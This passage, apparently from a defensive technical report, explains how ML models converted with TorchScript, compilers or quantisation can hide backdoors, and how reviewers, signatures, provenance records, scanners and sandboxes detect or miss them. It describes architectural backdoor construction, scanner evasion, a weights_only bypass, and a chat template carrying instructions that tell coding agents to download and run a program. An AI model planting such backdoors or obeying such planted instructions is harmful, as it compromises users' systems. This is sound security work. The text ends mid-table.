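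A source review is still useful in this case. Every operation in the graph comes from Python code that ran, either in the repository or in a library, so a reviewer can go through the branches and ask what the model would do without each one. That could reveal, before anyone converts the model, that conversion would drop the greying-out step. Testing the source model is less useful, because it gives the correct answer even when the trigger is present.

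An attacker may not need to add a suspicious branch to the code. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who only trains and publishes a model. The victim checks the model and then compiles it with unmodified software, and the compiler's rounding activates the backdoor. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the model's code, because the attack depends on the learned weights and on how the compiler rearranges the arithmetic. Researchers have made similar backdoors for quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. These backdoors stay dormant at full precision and become active after quantisation.

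An attacker who alters the compiler can add a backdoor while leaving the source, the training data and the weights clean. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a trigger detector to the models it compiled. The attack worked every time the trigger was present and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. For images, the trigger is a pattern of tiny colour changes in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. The patch has three colour channels, so it contains 300 values, each of which either changes or doesn't. That gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many for anyone to find the right one by trial and error.

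The researchers then examined a compiled language model with GHIDRA, a tool for analysing machine code. The backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. They think someone with prior knowledge of the attack could find the backdoor, but that finding it is intractable in general.

An attacker could distribute a compiler whose code nobody has audited, or contribute a malicious component to an existing one. PyTorch's supply chain was compromised in December 2022, when somebody hijacked a dependency of its nightly builds. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) lists the incident among the reasons to worry about structural backdoors. The incident involved hostile code rather than altered predictions, but it shows that attackers can reach the tools themselves.

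### Why an attacker might choose something easier

An attacker may have little reason to use tracing. The original yellow-square backdoor needed only altered training images. It works in the source model and in any faithful conversion, so the attacker does not have to predict how the user will deploy the model. It also leaves no odd branch in the code for a reviewer to find.

*(A)iSpy* (2026) compares clean and attacked versions of an image classifier in ONNX format, where the attack changed only the values of the weights. Both files have the same 49 operations in the same order, the same number of stored tensors and the same size of 42.65 MB. One version of the attack, which edited the weights directly without training, had a success rate of 38.19 per cent. The vanishing-check attack would need a misleading branch in the source as well as a backdoor in the weights, so it would take more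 work than attacking the weights alone and leave more evidence for a reviewer to find.

Clifford and colleagues also concede that when a user downloads a model somebody else has already compiled, it would be "just as easy" to supply one with a different kind of backdoor from their own. They still see advantages in theirs, because it is harder to detect and survives retraining. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how persistent structural backdoors can be. Researchers reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean data. A backdoor in the model's structure still worked 96.2 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for one in the weights. A tracing backdoor would not have this persistence if its harmful part were in the weights, as in the traffic-sign example.

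A tracing backdoor would appeal to an attacker mainly because tests of the source model miss it. Some backdoor detectors run a model on many inputs and look for patterns that change its answer. If the source code neutralises the trigger first, such a detector may find nothing. Chen and colleagues report that their models passed four detectors before compilation. This suggests that a backdoor can stay hidden until conversion, although they did not test tracing.

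As the sceptic also points out, the branch would be visible in the source, but reviewers could still miss it. Childress and colleagues mention a user study in which only 37 per cent of professional reviewers spotted an extra piece of graph that researchers had inserted. Reviewers might miss a misleading safety check even more often, since they generally like to see input checks.

There appears to be no documented case of anyone using tracing to hide a backdoor in a released model. The closest real-world evidence comes from other formats. In their survey, Childress and colleagues report that a scanner from the security company Protect AI has flagged publicly shared ONNX and TensorFlow models, including a file called SoccerTwos.onnx, for structures that resemble backdoors. They treat these models as suspicious rather than as confirmed attacks because no public analysis had shown that anyone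 could trigger the structures. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the victim of a successful tracing backdoor might notice only an occasional wrong prediction.

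## What can a reviewer see in a saved TorchScript file, and can it be tied to its source?

A TorchScript file is a zip archive that contains the program as readable text, so a reviewer who receives only "model.pt" can unpack it and see the operations the model will perform. Establishing that those operations came from the repository published beside the file is harder, because nothing in the format proves it.

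### What the archive contains

PyTorch's *TorchScript serialization*, which describes the format as of version 1.7.1, suggests opening a model with the standard unzip command. Protect AI's *TorchScript Model Arbitrary Code Execution Detected at Model Load Time*, a page in the company's guide to threats, also lists a version record. Together they give these parts:

| Part | Contents | Use to a reviewer |
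|---|---|---|
| code/ | The program, as text in Python syntax | Shows the operations and their order |
| data.pkl | The model's components and settings, in pickle format | Shows which component each tensor belongs to |
| data/ | The tensors, one file each | Allows comparison with published weights |
| constants.pkl | Tensors that the program uses as constants | May reveal values frozen during tracing |
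| Files ending in .debug_pkl | A map from the generated code to the original source | Shows where to look in the repository |
| version | A number for the file format | Shows which loaders can read the file |

For the small network with the ReLU threshold, data/ would hold w and b, and code/ would hold the multiplication, the addition and the threshold.

PyTorch writes numbers and strings directly into the code, so if tracing has fixed a divisor at 20, the reviewer can see the 20 there. A tensor constant may be too large for that, so the code contains only a reference such as `CONSTANTS.c0`, and the reviewer has to open constants.pkl to find the values. PyTorch's `freeze` function turns a model's components and attributes into constants. After freezing, the weights no longer appear under the names of their layers, and an extra tensor is harder to notice.

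When loading the file, PyTorch reads the constants and then data.pkl. Each time it reaches a component's name, it compiles the matching text in code/. A component can define a `__setstate__` method, which rebuilds the component from its saved data during loading. A reviewer should look for this method because the tensors it produces may differ from those in the archive.

PyTorch's ordinary save function makes a zip archive too. According to PyTorch, that archive has a data.pkl, a data folder and a version record, but no code folder. A reviewer can therefore quickly check whether a .pt file holds a TorchScript program by listing its contents. Unpacking the file is also safer than loading it. Protect AI warns that both the code and the pickle files can contain malicious instructions, and recommends treating TorchScript models as "executable code packages".

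### Three views of one model

PyTorch can print a loaded model in three ways. To see how they differ, take the worked example from earlier and move the division into a component of its own:

```
class Scale(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        if x.max() > 10:
            x = x / x.max()
        return x

class Model(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.scale = Scale()

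    def forward(self, x):
        return self.scale(x).sum()
```

Suppose the developer traces this model on [20, 5], so that Python enters the branch. The printouts below are slightly simplified, without types and source comments. The .code view shows the main method in Python syntax:

```
def forward(self, x):
    scale = self.scale
    return torch.sum((scale).forward(x))
```

The .graph view shows the same method as a list of instructions:

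```
graph(%self, %x):
  %scale = prim::GetAttr[name="scale"](%self)
  %y = prim::CallMethod[name="forward"](%scale, %x)
  %out = aten::sum(%y)
  return (%out)
```

Each line gives the name of a result, then the instruction, then its inputs in brackets. Instructions that begin with `aten::` are tensor operations. Those that begin with `prim::` connect the program's parts, such as by fetching a component or calling its method.

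Neither view contains the division, because it happens inside scale. In the forum thread *[JIT] [Mobile] Is isinstance() supposed to work with TorchScript*, a respondent explains that both views used to include the bodies of functions, but that PyTorch changed them to show calls. The .inlined_graph view replaces every call with what it does:

```
graph(%self, %x):
  %scale = prim::GetAttr[name="scale"](%self)
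  %m = aten::max(%x)
  %y = aten::div(%x, %m)
  %out = aten::sum(%y)
  return (%out)
```

Now the reviewer can see that the model divides every input by its largest entry. The test against 10 is still missing. Someone who reads only the top-level .code or .graph could approve a model without seeing most of its arithmetic. A reviewer can instead print each component separately, but has to print all of them.

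Real printouts are wordier. One line in the graph printed by Reed and Suo is an addition with three inputs, the third of which is the constant 1. PyTorch multiplies the second tensor by this number before adding it, so a −1 in the same place would turn the addition into a subtraction. The line ends with a comment giving a Python file's path and the line number 188. A reviewer can look up that line in the repository, but should treat the comment only as a lead, because it came from whoever made the saved file.

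TorchScript is therefore a poor way to keep a model secret. In *Can torch.jit.script model be reverse engineered?*, a developer asked whether scripting would make a model a black box to its recipients. Someone replied that anyone could load the file and read the code back.

### What the file no longer contains

A traced file keeps the recorded operations that contribute to the output, along with the weights and constants they use. It doesn't keep the branches that Python skipped during tracing, the comments, or any other explanation of the model's intended behaviour.

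This limits what a reviewer can learn from the file alone. For example, the source of the traffic-sign classifier greys out yellow patches, but its traced file looks like an ordinary classifier, with no gap in the graph where that step used to be. The reviewer needs the source to notice that the step is missing.

Scripting keeps branches that depend on the input, but it can drop others. In an example from the forum thread on isinstance, the source checks the type of a stored attribute. The resulting graph returns "hi" if the attribute is a string and adds 2 to it if it is an integer. The compiler resolves the type check during conversion and removes the unused branch, so the same source again produces two different programs.

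The example input is usually missing as well. A graph printed straight after tracing may show the example's shape, such as `Float(3, 4)` in Reed and Suo's printout, but the saved code normally describes each input only as a tensor. Some archives may contain example inputs, because PyTorch's loading function has an internal option to retrace a model "using stored inputs", so it is worth checking for them. If there are none, numbers frozen during tracing can give clues about the example. A constant of 20 where the source computes a maximum suggests that the example's largest entry was 20.

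### Harmful logic made from ordinary operations

The inlined graph of the worked example has a handful of lines. A modern image model has hundreds or thousands, many with generated names. If several components share a class name, PyTorch adds labels such as `__torch_mangle_0` and `__torch_mangle_1`, which don't indicate their purpose. Readable names are no more trustworthy, because the author chose them, and a component called Normalise can do anything. Unexplained numbers are common in legitimate models too. For example, the settings for MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, are a table of 15 rows with six numbers each.

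An attacker can exploit this with an architectural backdoor, which sits in a model's structure rather than its learned weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea. When the input contained a checkerboard pattern, the backdoor disrupted the model's internal values and made its answers almost random. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to any trigger and to answers of the attacker's choice.

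They did so by building logic gates from tensor operations. Let a and b each be 0 or 1. Then 1 − a means "not a", and

NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

where sign turns a positive number into 1 and leaves 0 as it is. The result is 0 if a and b are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any yes-or-no test from enough NAND gates, including a test for a particular pattern of pixels. In a graph, though, each gate is just two subtractions, an addition and a sign.

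Banning the operations involved would not help much. Langford and colleagues searched for other ways to make a NAND gate from four operations and found 1,067 that were exact and 7,709 that were nearly right.

Once a model can detect a trigger, multiplication is enough to act on it. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, use the formula

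h′ = h + s · T(x)

Here h is the normal value at some layer of the model, s is a fixed vector that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal, and T(x) is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Without the trigger the extra term is zero, so ordinary tests give the same results as for a clean model. The vector s is stored as a bias among the weights. In a TorchScript file, the code that computes T(x) would therefore be in code/ and s would be in data/, and neither would look strange alone. Clean models also multiply by zeros and ones, for instance to hide the padding at the end of a short sentence.

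A backdoor of this kind contains no Python "if", so tracing preserves it. Langford and colleagues assume a fairly careful victim, who looks for suspicious "if" statements in the source and then compiles the model to a graph before deployment, but neither precaution removes the backdoor. They built twelve types of backdoor, and all of them responded to the trigger every time without lowering accuracy on clean images. The median type added nine lines of code.

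### How to look for it in a graph

Langford and colleagues consider the compiled graph one of the clearest places to look for a backdoor that runs on a separate path. They recommend reading it after all optimisations, because these may change it. A diagram helps if the tool shows the operations, as the popular viewer Netron does. Torchviz draws only the parts of a network that have learned parameters, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors. Diagrams also cause false alarms. For example, part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor.

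They also suggest questioning any long run of operations without learned parameters, because a precise trigger detector needs such a run. Some legitimate components, such as the Mish activation function, have the same structure, so a reviewer would need a list of exceptions.

Another suggestion is to check the path from the input to the first learned layer and the path from the last learned layer to the output, and to skip most of the layers between. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can only recognise a trigger in data whose meaning is predictable, such as the raw input or the final output. This reasoning applies when users train the model themselves, but whoever supplies a TorchScript file has chosen its weights as well as its structure, and can work out what the values in a middle layer mean. The two paths are still a good place to start, but checking them can't rule out a trigger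 elsewhere in the graph.

### Do developers notice?

Langford and colleagues tested this on 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. Childress and colleagues' survey describes them as professional reviewers, which overstates their experience.

In the first part of the study, participants did not know about the backdoors. They saw the Python code of two models, had one minute to read each, and said which they preferred and why. In six of the eight pairs, one model had a backdoor. In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors are and warned that some models might contain one. Participants then had two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious.

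| Model with a backdoor | Preferred to a clean model | Backdoor found after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 2 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| GoogLeNet | 0 of 3 | 1 of 8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| SwinTransformer | 4 of 5 | 1 of 6 |
| All six | 12 of 36 (33%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

The last total is the sum of the rows; the figure in the paper's text is 10. Participants were unsure in about half of the cases they got right.

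They also suspected harmless code, picking out an innocent component 10 times in 25 reviews of clean models. They most often suspected a standard passage that downloads trained weights, followed by one that rescales the input using fixed numbers. In the first part, familiarity, simplicity and coding style influenced people's choices more than the backdoors did, and the few who remarked on a backdoor's code dismissed it.

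The backdoor in SwinTransformer used letters from other alphabets that look like an x, so several variables appeared to be one. The code editor warned about the unusual characters, yet only one review in six found the backdoor. A tool that follows each value through the graph would still tell the variables apart, because it doesn't depend on how their names look.

The researchers describe the results as anecdotal because there were so few participants. A professional with a whole day might do much better than a student with two minutes. But the participants had the original Python, whereas a TorchScript file has no comments and many generated names. Briglia and colleagues argue that detection is even harder in models that combine images and text, because these contain several connected modules.

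Langford and colleagues also gave the six models with backdoors to two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard generally did better than the human participants, though it also often flagged harmless parts, while GPT-3.5 found almost nothing. Both chatbots are now very old, so the test is a poor guide to what current chatbots would find.

### Rebuilding the file from its source

If a supplier publishes a repository and a traced model, matching class names and debug records that point to the right lines don't prove that the model was made from the repository's code. PyTorch compiles whatever text is in the model file's code/ directory, and anyone with a zip tool and a text editor can change that text while leaving the names and debug records alone.

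The most direct way to tie a saved file to its source is to make the file again. The reviewer loads the published weights into the version of the source they have read, then traces the model with the mode, options and example input the supplier used. They then compare the two archives part by part. The tensors in data/, the constants and the operations in code/ should all be identical. If everything matches, the supplier's file performs the same calculation as a trace of the reviewed source.

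Software engineers call a build reproducible if anyone can repeat it and get an identical file. Traced models seldom meet that standard, for several reasons:

- **Paths and names.** Debug records can include the folder where the source was during conversion, which differs between computers. The numbers in labels like `__torch_mangle_1` depend on what else PyTorch has converted in the same session, so tracing a model twice in a row can change them.
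- **Versions.** Another release of PyTorch may record or print the same function differently, as happened when functions began to appear as calls.
- **Hardware.** A trace may include the choice of CPU or GPU. If the tracer freezes a calculated number, its last digits may also vary from one processor to another.
- **The example input.** A different example may take a different branch or freeze a different constant.

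The first three mostly cause differences that a reviewer can recognise and set aside. PyTorch's developers chose the labelling scheme to keep the class name itself unchanged, which makes the labels easier for software to ignore.

A missing example input is a harder problem. The YOLOv7 project traces its model on random numbers, which nobody can recover unless somebody saved them. The reviewer can instead trace the source on several varied example inputs. Operations that are the same in every trace should also appear in the supplier's file. Where the traces differ, the traced model depends on the example input, and the supplier should explain which one they used and why.

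This procedure takes the weights as given. Reproducing them would mean repeating the training, which is possible in principle. When Langford and colleagues fixed the random seeds and switched off operations whose results vary between runs, separate training runs of small image classifiers gave weights that were identical to the last bit. Few reviewers could afford to repeat the training of a large model, even if they had the data.

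A mismatch can come from a different version of PyTorch, so it does not prove tampering. The model may also be unsafe even when there is a match, because the reviewer's own trace of the traffic-sign classifier would omit the safety check too.

### What a signature proves

Most users will never rebuild a model, so they rely on knowing who published it. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, argue that users often can't be sure who that is. They cite 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers upload models under other people's names. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads, but fewer than 2 per cent of its models are signed this way.

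A digital signature depends on a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Looking after private keys for years is a burden, so Meiklejohn and colleagues propose using Sigstore, a system originally made for open-source software. It works as follows:

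1. The publisher's computer creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
2. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that connects the public key to that identity. The certificate typically expires within minutes.
3. The publisher signs the model's hash and sends the signature to a public log, to which people can add entries but from which they can't remove any.
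4. The publisher releases the model along with the signature, the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.

A user can then check that a particular person or organisation signed the file. Because the log is public, publishers can also watch it for signatures they didn't authorise. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model in the company's name.

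Signing a model takes computing time, which is one objection to doing it. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured that time on a large server. A 14 GB model took 1.36 seconds to sign, and the largest they tried, at 2,276 GB, took about 32 minutes. Nearly all of that time was spent computing hashes, which the user has to repeat. Checking the signature itself added about 6 milliseconds.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of a model-signing library that works with any model format. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue using the related standard. However, recipients must still check signatures manually at download, and the signatures offer no protection if they skip this step.

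Even a valid signature gives a user "no information about what a model actually does or how it was produced", as Meiklejohn and colleagues put it. A publisher can, knowingly or not, sign a model that contains a backdoor. The signature would still show who is responsible for the model and whether anyone else had altered the file.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files that publishers often leave unsigned. Signing every file in the release and verifying the signatures when the model runs would block that attack. One signature on a TorchScript file covers both its program and its weights, but the code that prepares images for the model is usually in a separate file. If the publisher also signs the repository, the signatures show only that the same publisher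 released both, not that the TorchScript file was made from the code in that repository.

### What a provenance record adds

A provenance record describes how a file was made. The best-known framework for such records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the builder and lists the build instructions, parameters, environment variables and hashes of dependencies.

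For a traced model, a useful record would include the exact source version, the weights file's hash, the PyTorch version, the mode and settings, the example input or its hash, and the finished file's hash. With all of these, a reviewer could connect the file to its source and repeat the conversion. A general-purpose record might well leave out the example input, because most software builds have nothing like it. The publisher would then have to add it.

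A provenance record is only as reliable as whoever produces it. If a developer fills it in on their own laptop, it is a signed claim about what they did. The record is more reliable if an independent build service fetches the source, runs the conversion and signs the record itself, because the developer then can't substitute another file. The reviewer must still trust the service and its tools. Langford and colleagues recall the computer scientist Ken Thompson's argument, in a lecture published in 1984, that no amount of checking source code can rule out a backdoor in the compiler. Similarly, an altered converter could add something to the model that the source doesn't contain, even though every entry in the record is accurate.

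## What do model scanners detect, and what do they miss?

Few downloaded models come with a provenance record, so many organisations run a scanner on the file instead. A model scanner searches model files for dangerous code, usually without running the model. It can correctly pass a traced model that gives wrong answers, because it does not check the model's predictions.

### Reading a file without running it

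A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding Python objects. As Qin, Li and colleagues explain in *DITTO* (2026), Python works through its instructions one by one and keeps the unfinished objects on a stack, a pile with the newest item on top. Most instructions only add numbers, text or lists. The risky ones import a function or class from a Python library, call it, or alter an existing object. An ordinary weights file might begin like this:

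```
import  collections.OrderedDict
push    ()
call
```

These lines create the empty dictionary that will hold the weights. A hostile file can use the same instructions to import a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python then runs the attacker's command while loading the file.

A scanner lists the instructions without executing them and compares the imported names with a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, while Fickling uses an allowlist of functions known to be safe. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, combines the two. Python's libraries contain many dangerous functions, and a denylist misses any that nobody has thought to add. An allowlist flags harmless functions that nobody has approved yet.

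Some functions don't belong on either list. One example is getattr, which fetches a named part of an object. Some YOLO models need it to rebuild their detection layers, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous.

A scanner can check the pickle parts of a TorchScript file in this way and also search the program text for suspicious operators. Palo Alto Networks' *TorchScript Model Arbitrary Code Execution Suspected at Model Load Time* describes a category for files that contain such an operator but no conclusive evidence of malice, separate from the category for files that the company's scanner has judged malicious. A match on a name can also be wrong. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found that the scanner ModelAudit mistook the names of TorchScript parameters for dangerous Python functions.

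They tested four scanners on 84 malicious and 252 benign files from an existing dataset. They also tried the scanners on 41 malicious models they had found on Hugging Face by running the models and watching what happened.

| Scanner | Malicious files flagged, of 84 | Benign files flagged, of 252 | Hugging Face models flagged, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
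| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |

ModelScan and PickleScan did much worse on the newer models, some of which used functions missing from the scanners' lists. Fickling's odd result on the older dataset came partly from its failure to read PyTorch archives. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of Fickling on nearly the same files. That version caught every malicious file but wrongly flagged 96 of 254 benign ones. A scanner's published error rate may therefore depend heavily on its version and how the testers ran it.

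False alarms also take up reviewers' time. When Ali and Case ran all four scanners on 10,000 recent models, at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. Manual inspection confirmed that only 8 were malicious.

Qin and colleagues try to reduce this work with their own scanner, DITTO, which simulates the stack and examines how the file uses each imported function. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 benign models, it detected every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the benign ones. The researchers assembled this benchmark themselves, so an independent test would be useful. They also found that pickle is still common, with pickle-based models in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026.

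### Why a scanner can be right to pass a divergent model

The two files traced from the worked example give different answers on the same input. Neither imports a dangerous function or accesses the disk, so a scanner should pass both. A tool would need the source model or a record of its outputs to identify the wrong answer, and a file scanner normally has neither.

A scanner would also miss the change to the traffic-sign classifier whose greying-out step disappeared during tracing, because a missing step leaves nothing to match. Even a scanner that flags suspicious graph structures, as Protect AI's does for some formats, would find nothing unusual.

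Hostile code and hostile predictions are harder to tell apart when other software acts on a model's output. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on five language models downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. The files were in GGUF, a format that stores weights and settings as data, and each included a chat template, a short script that prepares the user's prompt. In three models, the template contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a program. No code had to run during loading, because an agent would carry out the attack later by following those instructions. An attacker can also put such behaviour in the weights, as in Weight2Shell, a demonstration reported by The Hacker News in *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026).

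### The weights_only setting and TorchScript

PyTorch recommended its weights_only setting as protection against hostile pickle files. In August 2025, Zhou and Song, two security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, presented a way around it at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences (*Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, 2025). They had noticed that torch.load, PyTorch's ordinary loading function, still accepted TorchScript files with the setting on. They then found several vulnerabilities and eventually ran code of their choice on the computer that loaded the model.

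The setting restricts pickle imports, but PyTorch runs the program in a TorchScript file with a separate engine. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a brief third-party summary of the Black Hat talk, this engine has more than 2,000 built-in operators. Two of them, `save` and `from_file`, allowed a model to write and read files. The program can call these operators without importing them from Python, so the setting doesn't block them. Anyone reading the code/ folder of an untrusted TorchScript file should look for both names, since an ordinary classifier doesn't need to write files when making predictions.

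An attacker who can write to any file on a computer can sometimes take it over, for example by adding their own key to the list it accepts for remote login. When Digregorio and colleagues recreated the flaw for a test, the harmful action happened when they ran the model, not when they loaded it, so a check that stops after loading would have missed it.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixes it. Conference Intel reports that the attack worked against vLLM, a program for serving language models, and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Both projects have since released fixes, but some software that depends on PyTorch required an old version and stayed vulnerable. A reviewer should therefore check the PyTorch version on the deployed system as well as on their own machine.

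Upgrading doesn't make an untrusted TorchScript file safe. Developers normally load these files with a different function, torch.jit.load, which has no weights_only setting.

Like the 2026 advisory mentioned earlier, *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports a memory fault that a model file can exploit with the setting on. The Comparitech newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* mentions a 2026 Black Hat Asia talk in which TorchScript files reached a memory flaw despite the setting. The speakers demonstrated the attack on a live installation of OpenSearch, a search engine. The newsletter doesn't give the PyTorch version, so it is unclear whether the attack works on current releases. The setting is still worth using, but it isn't a substitute for isolation.

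### When two programs read one file differently

A scanner and PyTorch can read the same file as different models. In work presented in a 2024 talk, Suha Hussain and colleagues made two kinds of deceptive file: ambiguous files, which two programs interpret differently, and polyglots, which are valid in more than one format.

A file can be ambiguous when its format's rules allow more than one reading. If a zip archive contains two entries with the same name, one program might use the first and another the last, so a scanner could check a harmless entry while PyTorch loads the other. Polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format, are possible because programs look for different features in a file. For example, a zip reader finds the archive's index at the end of the file, whereas readers for many other formats begin at the start, so both can read the same file.

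An attacker could build a file that loads one set of weights in the inspection tool and another in the deployed program. The file wouldn't need to contain hostile code, because both sets would be ordinary numbers. The deployed model would then give different predictions from the one the reviewer examined. A hash or signature wouldn't reveal the switch, because both programs open the same bytes.

Attackers have already exploited a similar mismatch to spread malware. PyTorch can still load an old format based on tar archives, which some scanners don't unpack. In March 2026, somebody used this format for a model on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, which gives an attacker a command line on the victim's computer. The model's description implied about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 kB. Ali and Case report that it was downloaded 108 times in three days and that none of the platform's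 scanners detected it in that time. To their knowledge, this was the first documented use of the technique outside research.

They also tested ten ways of packaging or disguising a malicious pickle. ModelScan detected 2, PickleScan and Fickling 3 each, and ModelAudit 5. Compressed files caused most of the failures. Qin and colleagues report a related weakness in pickle itself, which can refer to a function by number instead of by name. A malicious file can change what the number refers to before using it. ModelScan missed these files and Fickling couldn't scan them, but PickleScan flagged them.

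Two of the GGUF models had a Windows program attached after the last tensor, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. A tool that reads only the parts the model uses would miss the program.

A scanner can reduce the risk by locating and unpacking the model exactly as PyTorch would, as DITTO does, and by rejecting any file that matches more than one format. A reviewer can also load the file once on an isolated machine, save it again with PyTorch, then inspect and deploy the new copy. This drops duplicate entries and attached data, but any backdoor in the weights or graph remains.

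### Running the model in isolation

Dynamic analysis means running a program in a controlled environment and watching what it does. For models, researchers mostly watch system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, connects to a network or starts another program. This avoids many of the difficulties with packaging and function names, because malicious code must open a password file to steal it, however well the code is hidden.

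Three projects from 2026 use system calls in different ways. Digregorio and colleagues designed MOAT around the stages of a model's life: loading, inference (making predictions) and training. At each stage, a given framework normally performs only a few kinds of action on the host computer. The researchers ran 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then listed the actions they judged legitimate. Each list has 4 to 21 entries, and MOAT flags anything else. For instance, it would flag a model that connects to a remote server while loading from a local file.

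*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) presents DynaHug, a tool that counts the system calls a model makes while loading. DynaHug trains a machine-learning classifier on benign models for a single task, such as text generation, and flags models whose counts look unusual for that task.

Ali and Case's ModelShield runs a model on a generated input of a suitable type and size, such as a random image. It compares the system calls made during the run with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. Because PyTorch makes thousands of system calls of its own, ModelShield also identifies which calls came from the model.

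| | MOAT | DynaHug | ModelShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages tested | Loading and inference | Loading | Loading and inference |
| Malicious files detected | 59 of 80 | 2,011 of 2,025 | 47 of 84 |
| Benign files flagged | 0 of 254 | 1 of 2,025 | 0 of 252 |
| TorchScript | Tested on the 2025 flaw | Not covered | Supported, without separate results |
| Changed predictions | Explicitly excluded | Not measured | Not measured |

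These detection rates are not directly comparable. MOAT and ModelShield used versions of the same dataset, and many of their misses were files that did nothing harmful when run. Of the 37 files ModelShield missed, 16 only printed a message, and others were broken or needed Windows. Digregorio and colleagues argue that 21 of the files labelled malicious should count as benign, which would give MOAT a perfect score. Relabelling them is reasonable if the aim is to detect actual damage, but someone deciding whether to trust a supplier might still want to know that a weights file contains code to print a message.

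DynaHug's high score comes almost entirely from artificial examples, which the researchers made by inserting malicious code into benign models. The figures in the table are for text generation. For text classification and feature extraction (turning text into numbers for other programs to use), DynaHug wrongly flagged 1.4 and 0.9 per cent of benign models. Across all three tasks, the tests included only 46 real malicious models, and DynaHug caught 42. When Ali and Case tried it on their dataset, it flagged every file, including all 252 benign ones. They think this happened because it was trained only on text-generation models, so the result may reflect using it on the wrong task more than a flaw in the method.

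The larger surveys give a better idea of how these tools would perform on a public website. MOAT checked the loading of 77,974 Hugging Face models and flagged 23, all of them malicious. It excluded another 10,815 files because the necessary software was missing. ModelShield examined 145,000 models from three websites and found the 41 malicious ones mentioned earlier, all on Hugging Face. Of these 41, 19 acted only when the model ran, so a tool that watches only loading would have missed them.

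Neither survey shows how many malicious models the tool missed. In the one check Ali and Case made, ModelShield detected 5 of the 8 malicious models that the file scanners found among 10,000. Of the other three, two crashed before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. Ali and Case recommend using both types of tool.

Dynamic analysis can also miss code that waits for a particular date, input or computer. Malware sometimes checks whether someone is monitoring it, much as source code can check whether it is being traced. Digregorio and colleagues know of no model that does this in practice and don't claim that MOAT would resist it.

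All of these tools can miss a backdoor in a traced model even if it isn't disguised. Digregorio and colleagues note that matrix operations don't generate system calls, so monitoring those calls reveals almost nothing about the arithmetic behind a prediction. ModelShield would record the model's effects on the computer but not the label it predicted, even if a random test image happened to contain the traffic-sign classifier's yellow square. A sandbox that already runs the model could also save its outputs for a reviewer to compare with the source model's outputs on the same inputs.

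## How can a converted model be compared with its source?

A reviewer who has both the source model and the converted file can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Matching outputs are evidence only about inputs similar to those tested, so the choice of inputs matters a lot. The reviewer also has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same.

### Three standards of sameness

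Chen and colleagues define three standards for classifiers. In the table, M is the source model, C is the converted model, and argmax is the label with the highest score.

| Standard | Condition | Must hold for |
|---|---|---|
| Identical outputs | M(x) = C(x) | Every possible input |
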